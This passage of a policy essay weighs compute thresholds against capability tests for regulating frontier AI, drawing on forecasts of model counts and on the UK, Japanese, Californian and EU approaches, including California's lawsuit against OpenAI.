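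California turned to general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, claiming mainly that its practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

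*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) criticises how OpenAI developed and tested its models as well as what it told the public. SB 53 barely covers testing, but nuisance law applies regardless of how much compute a model used or whether it has been released. This gives some support to the British and Japanese view that general law can be useful. But a nuisance suit comes after the event, and Bonta's began almost four months after the attack.

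### What Britain and Japan went without

Britain and Japan gave up advance notice of who is covered, compulsory disclosure, and consequences for refusing to answer. Of these, only advance notice depends closely on a compute threshold, because officials can't test a model before it exists. California, however, has a threshold but gets no notice of training runs.

A government can require developers to provide information, and penalise them for refusing, without setting a compute threshold. Japan's draft would do both using tests of ability and domestic use, and Britain could give the UK institute a right of access to any model on the British market. Neither country had a compulsory information requirement or a penalty for refusal by December 2026. That was a separate choice, which the difficulty of setting a threshold doesn't explain.

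Compulsory disclosure would also help reduce the uncertainty that made both governments cautious. Singer and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. On their account, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Not knowing which rules would work is a reason to avoid detailed safety requirements, but a much weaker reason to avoid requiring companies to disclose information.

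In return, Britain and Japan avoided a threshold that would become outdated and would burden firms it covered by mistake. The benefit depends on how quickly the threshold would become outdated and which firms it would cover.

### How fast a fixed figure dates

Kumar and Manning (2025) give the most detailed forecast, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took roughly 90% of the total. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range.

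| Models released by the end of | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Each cell gives the median forecast, with the range that contained 90% of the results in brackets. In the median forecasts, about as many models pass 10^26 by the end of 2026 as had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024, and a similar number pass 10^27 by the end of 2028. To keep the count steady, a government would have to multiply its threshold by ten about every two years.

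Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method against 2020 to 2023, and its ranges contained every observed count. This was not a very hard test, because they had used those years to set up the model. The 2024 figure is a somewhat better check. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and the research group Epoch AI had counted 24, though Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

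Epoch's count reached 30 by mid-April 2025, after six new models in two months. At that pace it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the range of 32 to 64. Epoch's database of notable models leaves out less prominent ones, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The British and Japanese worry that a compute threshold would become outdated was justified. The EU threshold was expected to cover a handful of companies, and by now it probably covers dozens of models. But this is less of a problem than the count suggests. The count is cumulative, so it includes models that developers have withdrawn, and one company may account for ten of the models counted. Some models never reach the European market. The Commission can also change the threshold, although it had not yet done so.

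Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. If Model A were the largest, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models in a typical year through 2028, so the count would not keep growing. The British government suggested similar "dynamic thresholds" in 2024.

If a threshold moves with the frontier, a developer might not know where it is unless a regulator publishes it, because companies often keep their compute secret. A model would also drop out of the rules when somebody trained a bigger one, although people could use it to attack a hospital as easily as before. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier.

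### British and Japanese developers above the line

Most of the companies that a British or Japanese threshold would have covered are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind, in London, is the only company based in Britain that clearly qualifies. It developed Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, which Kumar and Manning put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold and half the Californian one. The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- or fivefold a year, so later Gemini models have very probably passed the Californian threshold of 10^26 too. But Google owns the company and already has duties under both the EU and Californian laws.

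Other British developers' models are well below the threshold. Stability AI is known for image generators, which take far less compute to train than frontier language models. The AI Office's guideline treats text-to-image models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, but their providers have only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

Japan probably had no developer above 10^25 FLOP when it passed its Act in 2025, based on an estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on two trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, is a more likely candidate because it has built a model with about 460 billion parameters. If all of them were active for every token, the model would need about 3.6 trillion tokens of training to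 reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times that to reach 10^26. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would raise the number of tokens needed.

These are rough estimates, and a Japanese company could have passed 10^25 since then without saying so. Even so, either threshold would probably have covered no more than one or two companies based in each country. A small start-up was also unlikely to be covered by accident at first. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, that cost will fall and smaller firms will be more likely to be covered, which is a reason to raise the threshold or, as California did for its heaviest duties, add a revenue test.

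A compute threshold in Britain or Japan would therefore have mostly burdened foreign companies that already had similar duties elsewhere. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have affected very little of the domestic innovation that ministers in both countries said they were protecting, although a foreign company might still have delayed a product to avoid more paperwork.

### Capable models below the line

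A compute threshold that is too low covers unremarkable models. Raising it would exclude some of them, but the law already misses Model B, which is dangerous, and would then miss more models like it. No single threshold can solve both problems.

Models can become more capable without more training compute. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's skill using little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Model A, 1% is 3 × 10^24, well below either threshold. A law therefore has to say whether somebody who modifies a model must count the original run too.

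Model B used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixtieth of Model A's compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is only an assumption, a company could match Model A's present ability with Model B's compute in a little under four years. Distillation could shorten that. A model built only for hacking could match Model A's hacking ability sooner still, because it wouldn't need Model A's other skills.

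Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, known as inference compute. A model does better when it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons at length before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not experimental. The paper is right that the European and American thresholds ignore inference. It is less reliable on Britain, where it describes regulation emerging around comparable benchmarks, although the government has published no bill.

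*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a log T + b log I, where T is training compute, I is inference compute, and a and b are weights. With equal weights, a model trained with 100 times less compute would get the same score if it used 100 times more inference compute. If inference had half the weight of training, it would need 10,000 times more. There is no agreement on the weights, and they probably differ between tasks.

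A worse problem with using the formula as a legal trigger is that inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on each user's choices. The developer of an open model like Model B does not know how long each user will let it run. The formula is more useful for deciding how much computing power testers should allow a model during a capability test.

Critics conclude that governments shouldn't rely on compute at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The theoretical case is strong, but the evidence about particular models is thinner. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can seldom show that a dangerous model was trained with little of it. In the UK institute's cyber tests, Chinese open models were only a short time behind closed ones. This fits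 the argument about efficiency, but it doesn't show how much compute the Chinese models used.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. They argue that compute should decide which models officials look at first, and that tests should then decide which ones need strict rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect but practical proxy and recommends capability evaluations as a further check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold can prompt a risk assessment before training starts.

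*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, takes a similar view. It accepts that companies can estimate compute in advance and that outsiders may be able to check it, but says that compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. The report concludes that lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone. It finds thresholds based on test results and real-world effects promising, but says they have practical problems too.

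This would work well for Model A. Its developer would notify officials before the run and agree a date for testing. If the model turned out to have only weak dangerous capabilities, the company would have lost little more than the time spent on a form and some tests. This also answers much of the complaint about covering firms by mistake, because those firms would no longer face the full set of duties just for being covered.

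It would fail for Model B, which would never be tested. Officials could lower the filter to 10^24, but if the forecast pattern holds at lower levels, well over a hundred models would have passed that figure by the end of 2026. Epoch's database misses many smaller models, so the real number would be higher. The UK institute evaluated just over 30 models in its first two years. A filter that low would need far more testers, or quick automated tests that only pick out models for closer study.

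The better remedy is probably a second way to bring models under the law, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller ones. A law could also cover any model that passes a published test of hacking skill, whatever its compute, though a small company would then need to know how to run the test. Neither approach could recall an open model's weights once they were released, so the test would have to come before release to be of much use.

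Britain already has something like this second route but not the first. Staff at the UK institute might well examine Model B before any official in Brussels or Sacramento had reason to. They would learn of Model A's training only if its developer chose to tell them.
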